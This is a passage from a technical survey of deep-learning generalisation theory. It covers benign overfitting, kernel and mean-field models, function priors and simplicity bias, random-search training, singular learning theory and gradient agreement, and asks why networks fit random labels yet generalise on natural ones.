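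The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be these variances, which are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. Two quantities measure how many directions effectively remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$$

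If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both quantities equal their number. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, when $k^*$ is well below $n$, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

up to constant factors. Interpolation is therefore nearly harmless if a few directions have high variance and far more than $n$ directions have low variance.

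Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with a variance of 1, and 100,000 directions with a variance of 0.0001. The solution then splits into two parts:

- The simple part uses the ten high-variance directions and does the predicting. It behaves like ordinary regression with a mild penalty on large weights. Estimating ten coefficients from 1,000 noisy examples adds an error of about $10/1{,}000$, or 1 per cent of the noise variance.
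- The spiky part uses the 100,000 low-variance directions and does the memorising. In so many dimensions any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so the model can correct its answer on one training example with hardly any effect elsewhere. At a new input, each correction is about 316 times weaker. The 1,000 corrections have random signs and largely cancel, which adds another 1 per cent of the noise variance.

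If the labels are pure noise, the spiky part still fits them exactly, but the simple part learns almost nothing, so the predictions for new inputs are close to zero. The two cases use the same model and algorithm and differ only in whether the labels depend on the high-variance directions.

A label rule that depends only on the low-variance directions would fare almost as badly as random labels. With 1,000 examples, the smallest-norm fit recovers only about 1 per cent of such a rule, even without noise. Labels are learnable in this model when they depend mainly on the high-variance directions of the inputs, just as labels are learnable with a kernel when they align well with it.

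Few covariances meet these conditions if the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and the covariance is fixed. For example, if the variances fall as $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, interpolation becomes harmless in the limit only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Many more covariances meet the conditions when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. The pixels of CIFAR-10 have too few dimensions for this, since each image has 3,072 numbers and there are 50,000 training images. A linear model would first have to map the images into a much larger space of features.

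The theorem also assumes that the inputs are built from statistically independent components, which is doubtful for features computed from photographs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that when the learner minimises other norms, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, harmless interpolation can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian.

These results partly answer the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues that no theorem links an individual model's low norm to generalisation. Such a theorem exists for wide networks with well-aligned labels. With noisy labels, however, a small norm guarantees little by itself, and the proof relies on assumptions about the inputs, much as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue it must.

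### One model that learns a rule and memorises facts

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) treats memorisation as part of the task. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors with $d$ coordinates. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, an input gets the label that a hidden linear rule assigns to it. Otherwise a coin flip decides its label, which counts as a fact to memorise. The learner does not know which labels are facts.

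The labels range from all learnable at $\varepsilon = 0$ to all random at $\varepsilon = 1$. A good learner has to apply the hidden rule to new inputs and return the memorised label for each fact. A linear model can't do both well, because a weight vector close to the rule gets about half of the facts wrong.

For kernel methods, Farné and colleagues derive both error rates in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives exact formulas but is not a fully rigorous proof. For kernels that depend on the normalised inner product $\rho$ of two inputs, only two numbers matter:

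$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0)$$

Different random inputs are almost perpendicular, so their $\rho$ is near 0, and the slope $\mu_1^2$ determines how strongly the kernel picks up the linear rule. An input compared with itself has $\rho = 1$, and the additional similarity $\mu_\star^2$ lets the model change its answer on one training example without affecting others, as the spiky part does in linear regression.

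Their main result is that, with squared error, one kernel predictor can memorise every fact and also learn the rule as well as any kernel in this family can. This happens when

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} = \left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right)^{-1/2}$$

The ratio is about 1.03 when 10 per cent of labels are facts and 0.43 when half are. When more of the labels are facts, the kernel must put more weight on memorising.

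This condition follows from a formula for the best regularisation. If $\lambda$ is the strength of an explicit penalty on the weights, the model learns the rule best when $\lambda + \mu_\star^2$ equals a particular multiple of $\mu_1^2$. The capacity for memorising, set by $\mu_\star$, therefore acts as a built-in penalty on the simple part. At the ideal ratio of $\mu_\star$ to $\mu_1$, no explicit penalty is needed. If $\mu_\star$ is smaller, the best predictor needs an explicit penalty and does not memorise all the facts. If $\mu_\star$ is larger, the model memorises all the facts but learns the rule less well.

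When 10 per cent of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the lowest error on the rule with this method is 20.8 per cent. The lowest error possible with any method is 20.1 per cent.

For any of these kernels, the error on the rule eventually falls as $(n/d)^{-1/2}$, while the best possible error falls faster, as $(n/d)^{-1}$. At 100 examples per dimension, the formula for large samples gives an error of about 2.4 per cent when none of the labels are facts, 3.1 per cent when 10 per cent are and 7.3 per cent when half are. The model therefore reproduces the gradual decline in accuracy seen in networks trained on partly random labels, a decline that the norm-based bounds exaggerate.

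Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs kept their natural labels, and automobiles, which made up 20 per cent of the training images, received random ones. Kernel regression showed the same kind of trade-off as in the theory. However, two numbers no longer fully describe the kernel, and the theory does not predict the measured errors.

### Models that learn features

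All these models predict with features that training doesn't change. In practice, networks learn features suited to their data, and the models leave out whatever this learning adds to generalisation. *Fit without fear* (2021) argues that kernels are a key to understanding deep learning, but says it is still unclear whether they can conclusively explain why deep learning generalises.

A fixed kernel provably does worse than a neural network on some tasks. Colin Wei, Jason Lee, Qiang Liu and Tengyu Ma constructed a classification problem in $d$ dimensions that a two-layer network with weight decay can learn from on the order of $d$ examples, while the network's own tangent kernel needs at least on the order of $d^2$. The network has to find the few coordinates that matter, whereas the kernel spreads its weight over all of them. The result applies to the network with the lowest regularised loss,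 which ordinary training may not find.

Mean-field limits describe very wide networks whose features do change. The main difference is in how the output is scaled:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max\{\langle w_r, x\rangle,\ 0\}$$

Dividing by $m$ instead of $\sqrt{m}$ makes each unit's contribution so small that the network can fit the labels only if the units' weights change substantially. This changes the units' on-off patterns and therefore the kernel. As $m$ grows, we can describe the distribution of the units' weights instead of tracking each unit. Training moves this distribution in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Several groups derived this description for two-layer networks in 2018.

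In the mean-field description, the network's output is linear in the distribution over neuron parameters. This makes the loss convex in that distribution, and theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, training reaches the lowest possible loss. These results explain why training succeeds, but training also succeeds on random labels, so distinguishing natural labels from random ones would need a further argument about new data. Arora and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the mean-field description explains how finite networks train.

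Simon and colleagues list the contrast between fixed-kernel and feature-learning training among the useful simplifying limits of current theory. They also note that no one has yet found a simple way to characterise real data distributions. Models of hierarchical data are one attempt to do so.

For now, the evidence on learned features and memorised facts comes mainly from experiments. Farné and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images from their CIFAR-10 task, of which 1,228 were automobiles with random labels. To test whether the same features can support both the rule and the facts, they then froze the learned features and refitted only the last layer, with different amounts of regularisation.

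| Features | Result when the last layer has the lowest test error on cats and dogs |
|---|---|
| Random, two layers | forgets a substantial fraction of the facts |
| Learned, two layers | lower test error and better recall, but still forgets some facts |
| Learned, four layers | much lower test error than with random features, and recalls every fact |

The features learned by the four-layer network behave like the ideal kernel in the theory, for which the model that generalises best also memorises everything. The task may make this easier than usual, because only the automobiles have random labels, and they look unlike cats and dogs. A network could use separate features for them, which would be harder if the random labels were scattered among the cats and dogs.

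Farné and colleagues do not attribute the improvement to depth alone, and they have no theory of how training produces such features. Analysing the Rules-and-Facts task is an open problem even for a two-layer network with a trainable first layer. They suspect that such a network might memorise the facts and still learn the rule at the faster rate of $(n/d)^{-1}$.

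## Random-sampling experiments and the preference for simple functions

The theory of wide networks predicts a low error when the labels suit a network's initial features. Researchers can test a related idea, that ordinary networks favour simple functions even before training, by drawing the weights at random and recording which functions result. This test doesn't require a theory of training. Simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones. If training is biased in the same way, it will fit natural labels with a simple function where one exists, and produce a complex one only when nothing simpler fits, as with random labels.

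### The function prior of a random network

Many settings of the weights give the same classifier. The function prior $P(f)$ is the probability that randomly drawn weights give the classifier $f$. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) estimates this prior for a network small enough to sample directly. The network takes seven bits as input and returns one bit, so there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. With two hidden layers of 40 units each, it can express almost all of them.

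They drew up to $10^{10}$ sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. The frequency of the $r$-th most common function closely followed $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, which predicts that the most common function appears in about 1 per cent of draws. If all functions were equally likely, hardly any would appear twice. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference to the results.

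To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of its 128 output bits and calculated the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity. This counts the new patterns that appear as we read the string from left to right, an idea also used in file compression. All the frequent functions had low complexity. The result fits an upper limit from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f) + b}$$

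Here $K(f)$ is the estimated complexity, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. The limit implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple, but it doesn't prove that networks are biased towards simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar patterns with other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function.

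One experiment examined how random convolutional networks labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, because there are too many possible functions on photographs to list. It measured the complexity of each labelling by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the images. The more probable labellings had lower ratios, indicating lower complexity.

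These probabilities are too small to estimate by counting, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated them with a Gaussian process. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow such a process, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. For sets of ten MNIST images, where counting is possible, the Gaussian process and a real network gave nearly the same probabilities.

The same method estimates $P(S)$, the probability that random weights label a whole training set correctly. They calculated it for 10,000 images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two groups of five, and used it in a PAC-Bayes bound. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, consists of clothing images. The last column of the table converts each bound back into $-\log_2 P(S)$ per image. For comparison, a random two-way label contains one bit.

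| Dataset | Network | Test error (per cent) | Bound (per cent) | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 | 0.21 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0 | 48.5 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1 | 51.8 | 1.05 |

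As Valle Pérez and colleagues corrupted more of the labels, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose with the test error. The function prior therefore separates natural labels from random ones, and for MNIST it gives an informative bound.

The results for CIFAR-10 are much weaker. At 0.96 bits per label, the natural labels are still more than $10^{100}$ times as probable as the average labelling, but the bound is barely better than guessing. For the fully connected network, the bound is worse than guessing, although the network's actual error was 34.1 per cent. So although the prior favours the natural labels, it accounts for little of the network's success.

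The bound also assumes that training chooses among the networks that fit the training data perfectly roughly as random sampling would. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the seven-bit problem with two variants of stochastic gradient descent, because the plain version did not reach zero training error. The probability that training found a given function was close to the Gaussian process estimate, with some scatter. They call this promising evidence but say the question needs much more work.

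### Weakening the preference

A correlation between simplicity and good generalisation could have some other cause, so Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the preference for simple functions and observed how the error changed. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and an S-shaped nonlinear function, tanh. In such networks, drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference. They varied the standard deviation of that distribution, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8. At $\sigma_w = 1$, the function prior resembled that of a network with the usual nonlinear function.

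In one experiment, networks were trained to zero error on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested on the other 64. For simple target functions, networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ made far more errors than those with $\sigma_w = 1$. For very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picks at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on any target.

Networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ give poor results even though they still strongly prefer simple functions, because complex functions are far more numerous. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function at this setting. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the probability of each one must shrink as $2^{-K}$ to keep the total probability the same at every level of complexity. If it shrank only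 as $2^{-K/2}$, random weights would produce some function of complexity 120 about $10^{15}$ times as often as some function of complexity 20. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the total was nearly the same at every level, while at $\sigma_w = 8$ it was concentrated on complex functions.

Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts, so gradient descent itself might have caused the difference. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from the prior and the data alone:

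$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big(1 - \epsilon(K)\big)^n$$

$P(K)$ is the total prior probability of functions with complexity $K$, and $\epsilon(K)$ is the lowest error on the target among those functions. The second factor is the probability that a function with that error fits $n$ training examples. The formula captured the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks for three target functions, several training set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$. This is good evidence that the function prior caused most of the difference, at least in this small problem.

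The image experiments support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with depth, and on MNIST images a larger $\sigma_w$ made complex functions more common among random networks. When they corrupted 25 or 50 per cent of the MNIST labels, the networks with the stronger preference lost much of their advantage. But they could not calculate the second factor of the formula for images, so they could not rule out an effect of training in these experiments. They also found no way to make the preference much stronger than it is in standard networks.

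### Random search instead of gradient descent

Removing gradient descent is another way to isolate the architecture's contribution. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they call guess-and-check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it labels all the training images correctly, and otherwise starts again. With few training images, the resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones.

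In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues describe very small experiments, with two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with just over 10,000 weights. That was enough weights for some settings to fit the training images but misclassify 10,000 test images, so the good results were not inevitable.

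Guess-and-check cannot scale to ordinary training sets. If each label were a coin flip, fitting 32 images would take about four billion draws. Even at the 0.21 bits per label estimated for MNIST, fitting 10,000 images would take about $2^{2{,}100}$ draws. Chiang and colleagues also tried other gradient-free searches on somewhat larger training sets and found similar accuracy. But these searches improve a network step by step, so they do not sample weight space evenly, and according to the slides, the results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

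The comparison with gradient descent also grouped networks by their training loss, after rescaling the weights. According to the slides, gradient descent would have done much better without this grouping, because most networks found by guess-and-check had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the similarity depended on a poor choice of starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks from 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guess-and-check averaged 82.8. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent averaged 96.3 per cent, but guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications.

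Large starting weights produce large scores, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is low, the gradients are tiny, and training practically stops. With smaller weights, training keeps widening the margins. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, yet further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

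Both the architecture and the training algorithm therefore contribute. Guessing would be right half the time. Random search was 33 percentage points more accurate than that, and gradient descent was 46 points more accurate. Gradient descent cut the error from random search's 17.2 per cent to 3.7 per cent, which is too large an effect to dismiss as fine-tuning. Peleg and Hein conclude that the best solutions occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, and that gradient descent still finds them.

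Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. Wider networks did better when trained by gradient descent, but the accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guess-and-check too, but that conclusion depended on how they rescaled the loss. It reversed when Peleg and Hein used a measure more closely tied to the distance between images and the decision boundary.

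Adding layers made guess-and-check less accurate, and either reduced the accuracy of gradient descent or left it unchanged. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but do not claim that depth is harmful with larger training sets.

Later evidence is mixed. For matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network, theorists have proved that guess-and-check gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the volume hypothesis can fail when data are scarce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the experiments for and against the hypothesis used training sets of different sizes, and it studies the sizes in between with a sampling method from statistical physics. Its networks have binary weights and are still far from the small Inception network on 50,000 images.

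Random search can still memorise. Averaged over all two-way labellings of 16 images, random weights have a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing a given labelling, so random search can fit many random labellings. Natural and random labels differ in how large a share of weight space fits them.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains mathematically why some functions take up more of weight space than others. For example, the network $f(x) = a \tanh(bx)$, which has one hidden unit and two weights, returns zero for every input whenever $a$ or $b$ is zero. All the settings on these two lines in weight space therefore give the zero function. Any other function the network can express comes from only two settings, $(a, b)$ and $(-a, -b)$.

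The theory measures the volume of the weights whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. For small $\epsilon$ and up to logarithmic factors, this volume shrinks as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is called the learning coefficient. In the example, with squared error, $\lambda$ is 1/2 when the best function is zero and 1 when it is any other function the network can express. For $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the volume is then about a thousandth in the first case and a millionth in the second, ignoring constants. In a conventional statistical model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, but it can be much smaller in a neural network because many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged.

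A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the weights and updates it on the data. Watanabe proved that with many examples, the learner favours the region of weight space with the lowest value of

$$n L + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the average training loss of the best weights in the region. The expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$. With 1,000 examples, a function whose $\lambda$ is higher by 1/2 has to reduce the total training loss by at least 3.5 to be preferred. The learner thus starts with simple functions and moves to more complex ones when the data justify it. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a blog post that introduces the theory, argues on this basis that "overparameterised" models are not really overparameterised, and that broad basins in the loss are only part of the story.

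However, the theorems describe Bayesian learning, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through weight space instead of sampling it in proportion to volume. Peleg and Hein's results show that this difference can matter a great deal. The two also differ on random labels. Fitting 50,000 random labels perfectly makes the data $10^{50{,}000}$ times as probable as guessing does, but for a typical labelling the weights that achieve this have a prior probability of only about $10^{-50{,}000}$. These factors cancel, so a Bayesian learner gains little by memorising, but gradient descent memorises the labels anyway. The formulas also assume that the number of examples grows while the network stays fixed, whereas the networks in the randomisation experiments had many more weights than examples.

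Another objection is that a function can take up a large volume and still be wrong. In the one-unit network, the zero function takes up the most volume whatever the data are. This preference helps if the true function is zero, but otherwise it delays learning until there are enough examples to overcome it. To explain the low error on photographs, the theory would have to show that functions which recognise cats and ships have small learning coefficients.

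### Wilson's case for a soft preference

Wilson puts the preference for simplicity at the centre of a general account of generalisation. Instead of limiting what a model can express, we can allow it to express anything and add a soft preference for simple functions. A polynomial of high order shows how this works:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=0}^{J} w_j x^j, \qquad \text{penalty} = \sum_{j=0}^{J} \gamma^j w_j^2, \quad \gamma > 1$$

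The penalty rises with the power of $x$, so the polynomial uses high powers only when low ones do not fit. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted polynomial is nearly straight. Yet a polynomial of order 150 with such a penalty can fit pure noise perfectly. In Wilson's tests on three regression problems, a polynomial of order 15 with this penalty did at least as well as an unpenalised one of order 2 or 15, regardless of the problem's complexity or the amount of data.

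The polynomial can fit noise and still learn a pattern where there is one, as can the Gaussian process that fits partly corrupted CIFAR-10 labels. An explanation based on a property unique to neural networks would not cover either case.

Wilson infers from guess-and-check that the biases of stochastic gradient descent can improve generalisation but are not necessary for it. The corrected comparison by Peleg and Hein is consistent with this, since 82.8 per cent is well above chance, but it does not support Wilson's stronger claim that guess-and-check can be competitive with gradient descent.

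The polynomial example also shows that the preference has to suit the data. Wilson discusses a textbook result in which a Bayesian comparison favoured polynomials of intermediate order over larger ones, and attributes it to a prior that treated all the coefficients alike. Changing the prior would not change which functions the large polynomial could express, so flexibility alone was not enough. Wilson also considers it unclear why neural networks learn features from data so efficiently. The general account therefore does not explain why the small Inception network does much better on photographs than other models that can also fit anything.

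### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to generalisation. This objection applies to Wilson, to Mingard and colleagues, and to several other researchers. All of them identify a built-in preference among the models that fit the data perfectly, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and take for granted that simpler models predict better. Their explanation of the low error depends on this last assumption.

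Classical theory doesn't need this assumption, because a small class made up entirely of complicated functions has the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones. Using the name "Occam's razor" both for preferring small classes and for preferring simple functions hides this difference.

Sterkenburg and colleagues see the dependence of description length on file format as one case of a wider problem. Similarly, small weights in one parameterisation may correspond to large weights in another, so the choice of language for describing a model is part of the inductive bias.

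The function prior partly answers this objection. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine $P(f)$, so nobody has to choose a language to calculate it, and the bound based on $P(S)$ doesn't involve simplicity. We could stop using the word "simplicity" and say only that random networks produce some functions more often than others. But we would still have to explain why natural labels are among the more common functions. Having a short program doesn't ensure this, since some functions with short programs are very hard for networks to learn.

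Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways of closing the gap, one of which is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes a basic principle of inductive reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this assumption too strong to be credible in general. They also object that treating the success of machine learning as evidence for a simple world reverses the explanation, since the success is what we want to explain. Mingard and colleagues reason in this reversed direction when they suggest that the success reveals something deep about nature. The estimates of $P(S)$ avoid this problem because they use only the training labels. They show that the labels of MNIST suit random networks well and those of CIFAR-10 only slightly, but this is evidence only about those two datasets.

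The simplicity might instead come from the way people make datasets. Researchers choose what to record, sort it into classes and standardise it, which may leave patterns that a machine can find by trying many functions quickly. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this could be part of the answer, but note that people do little to construct the text that language models learn from. In the randomisation experiments, the photographs are equally well curated under natural and random labels, so the explanation must depend on how people matched labels to images, not on the selection of images alone.

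The remaining option is to make assumptions about one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs follow very specific probability distributions, with characteristic correlations among many pixels and power-law statistics, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting this structure. Damien Teney and co-authors argue that the simplicity preference comes from the nonlinear function that networks usually use, and that it suits image classification but not data in tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this approach as a retreat, because it replaces a general principle with separate studies of each domain, and because the bias that helps in a given domain may not be a preference for simplicity.

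Narrowing the claim in this way matters little for explaining the contrast between natural and random labels. The puzzle concerns networks trained on particular datasets such as CIFAR-10, and a correct account of photographs would resolve it for those image datasets even if tables needed a different account. The account of photographs would have to show, from their structure, why networks fit their natural labels more easily than random ones, and why the functions that fit the natural labels also label new images correctly.

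## Observations of networks as they fit real and random labels

Researchers have also watched networks fit natural and random labels, recording which examples the networks fit first, how the examples' gradients relate to one another, and what the layers contain after training. Many of these observations differ between the two kinds of label, but it is harder to show that any of the differences explains generalisation.

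### Shared patterns first, noise later

A lookup table stores every example equally easily. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether this is true of neural networks in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained a fully connected network 100 times, each time from different random weights and for a single pass through the data, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With natural data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. The variation for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network used some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

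They also trained networks with 20 to 80 per cent of the labels randomised. Accuracy on correctly labelled new images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels. During this second phase, the decision boundaries became much more densely packed around the images.

Networks needed more passes to fit larger training sets perfectly, and the increase was much greater for noise images than for natural ones. Attri and Guth later found the opposite trend for photographs with random labels, so the effect of training set size may depend on which part of the data is random.

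Some regularisers slow memorisation more than they slow learning. Arpit and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with six types of regulariser at various strengths. Dropout was the most effective at lowering training accuracy on random labels without lowering validation accuracy on natural ones, especially when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. This result does not explain why networks also generalise without regularisers.

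*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) points out that Arpit and colleagues give no rigorous explanation for the order of learning. A rigorous explanation does exist for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit noise late in training.

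The order of learning explains why stopping training early can help when some labels are wrong. But networks that fit every natural label still generalise, so an explanation also has to show why fitting the last, hardest examples does not undo what the network learned earlier.

### The gradient-agreement hypothesis

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposes a mechanism that could account for both the order of learning and the final result. It works as follows:

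1. Each example has its own gradient, and examples that share a pattern have similar gradients.
2. Training follows the average gradient. Similar gradients reinforce one another in this average, while unrelated ones do not.
3. The weights therefore change most in directions that lower the loss on many examples at once.
4. A change that many examples support would have happened without any one of them. The training algorithm is then stable, and stable algorithms generalise.

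When labels are random, similar photographs may have different labels. Their gradients then point in scattered directions, and the network has to fit each example separately. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) similarly explains that networks learn correctly labelled examples first because the gradients of wrongly labelled ones partly cancel early in training.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate the idea with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has its own feature, and in the "real" dataset all the examples also share a sixth feature that predicts the label. The gradients from all four examples change the sixth weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as the others. When the model fits the training data, this weight is 0.8 and the four individual weights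 are 0.2, so the output for a new example is 0.8 times the correct value. In the "random" dataset, which lacks the shared feature, the individual weights grow to 1 and the output for a new example is zero. These weights would also fit the real dataset perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't find them there.

They measure agreement among $m$ examples by

$$m\alpha = m\,\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^2\big]}$$

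where $g$ is the gradient of a single example and the averages are over all $m$ examples. The value is 1 if all the gradients are perpendicular and $m$ if they are identical. It can be read as the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps the network to fit in one step. In the illustration it is 2.5 for the real dataset and 1 for the random one.

For wide networks with a fixed kernel $H$, we can calculate gradient agreement from the labels. At the start of training, when the outputs are close to zero, it equals $2\,y^\top H y/n$ for squared error. In the earlier worked example with 1,000 images, random labels give about 1, and labels with 99.9 per cent of their squared length in the top ten directions give about 80. If that share drops to 99 per cent, agreement falls only to about 79, although the error bound nearly doubles from 0.26 to 0.50. Gradient agreement can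 thus detect a shared pattern, but it is a poor measure of how much else the network must memorise.

### Measurements and interventions

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on ImageNet and on a version with every image replaced by noise. They measured agreement on samples of 50,000 examples. With real photographs, agreement peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. With noise images, it usually stayed below 5, and each example helped only one or two others.

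This comparison changes the images as well as how the labels relate to them. Photographs share shapes even when their labels are random, but noise images don't, so the low agreement may not carry over to photographs with random labels.

AlexNet gave a less clear result. Agreement on noise images reached 40, the same as ResNet-50's peak on real photographs, although AlexNet's peak on real photographs was more than twice that. In AlexNet's first layer, agreement on noise images was close to 1, but high values in later layers raised the average. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that a single number for the whole network is a crude measure.

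Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove a bound on the generalisation gap that shrinks as agreement, $\alpha$, rises. The bound depends on agreement through the factor $\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$. When each example helps 20 in a sample of 50,000, $\alpha$ is 0.0004, which reduces this factor by only 0.02 per cent. The bound is therefore almost the same for real photographs and noise, and they describe it as extremely loose.

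Their interventions are better evidence. If memorisation depends on gradient directions that few examples support, suppressing those directions should prevent memorisation. To test this, they computed the average gradient on each of three small batches and updated every weight by the median of the three values instead of their mean. The table gives the difference between training and test accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points.

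| Training images replaced by noise | Mean of three batches | Median of three batches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half | 77.13 | 25.90 |

When noise replaced half the images, the network trained with medians learned the real photographs but not the noise. When noise replaced all the images, this network learned nothing, while a network trained in the ordinary way memorised them. On the unaltered dataset, however, training with medians removed less than a tenth of the gap.

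Chatterjee had earlier run a similar test with random labels on MNIST, limiting the most extreme per-example gradients for each weight. When the limit applied to at least the two highest and two lowest values in each batch of 100, training accuracy did not exceed the share of correct labels. Blocking weakly supported directions therefore also hinders memorising random labels.

Direct measurements on partly mislabelled MNIST digits were less decisive. Chatterjee sampled 400 examples and 600 weights, and compared how much correctly and wrongly labelled examples contributed to lowering the loss. The difference in the first ten training steps was "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

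Gradient agreement may also explain why some examples are easy. Chatterjee and Zielinski built an easy training set from 500,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 reliably learns early, and a hard one from 500,000 that it learns late. The easy set had higher agreement and a smaller generalisation gap. A network trained on the hard set classified only 17 per cent of easy photographs correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on other easy ones. This counts against the idea that easy examples are merely those far from the decision boundary, since a network that had learned the hard examples should then have classified the easy ones well.

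Researchers have no agreed way to measure the effect. *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) calculates agreement separately within each class, while *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) compares each example's gradient with the network's weights. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's own earlier conclusion that the connection between agreement and generalisation "is complicated".

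A deeper objection is that the hypothesis nearly restates what it should explain. For a small step, the inner product of two examples' gradients measures how much training on one lowers the loss on the other. If the network has not trained on the second example, that reduction in loss is generalisation over a single step. The hypothesis usefully breaks generalisation down into many such steps, but it does not explain why two different photographs of cats have similar gradients in a convolutional network.

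### What networks learn from random labels

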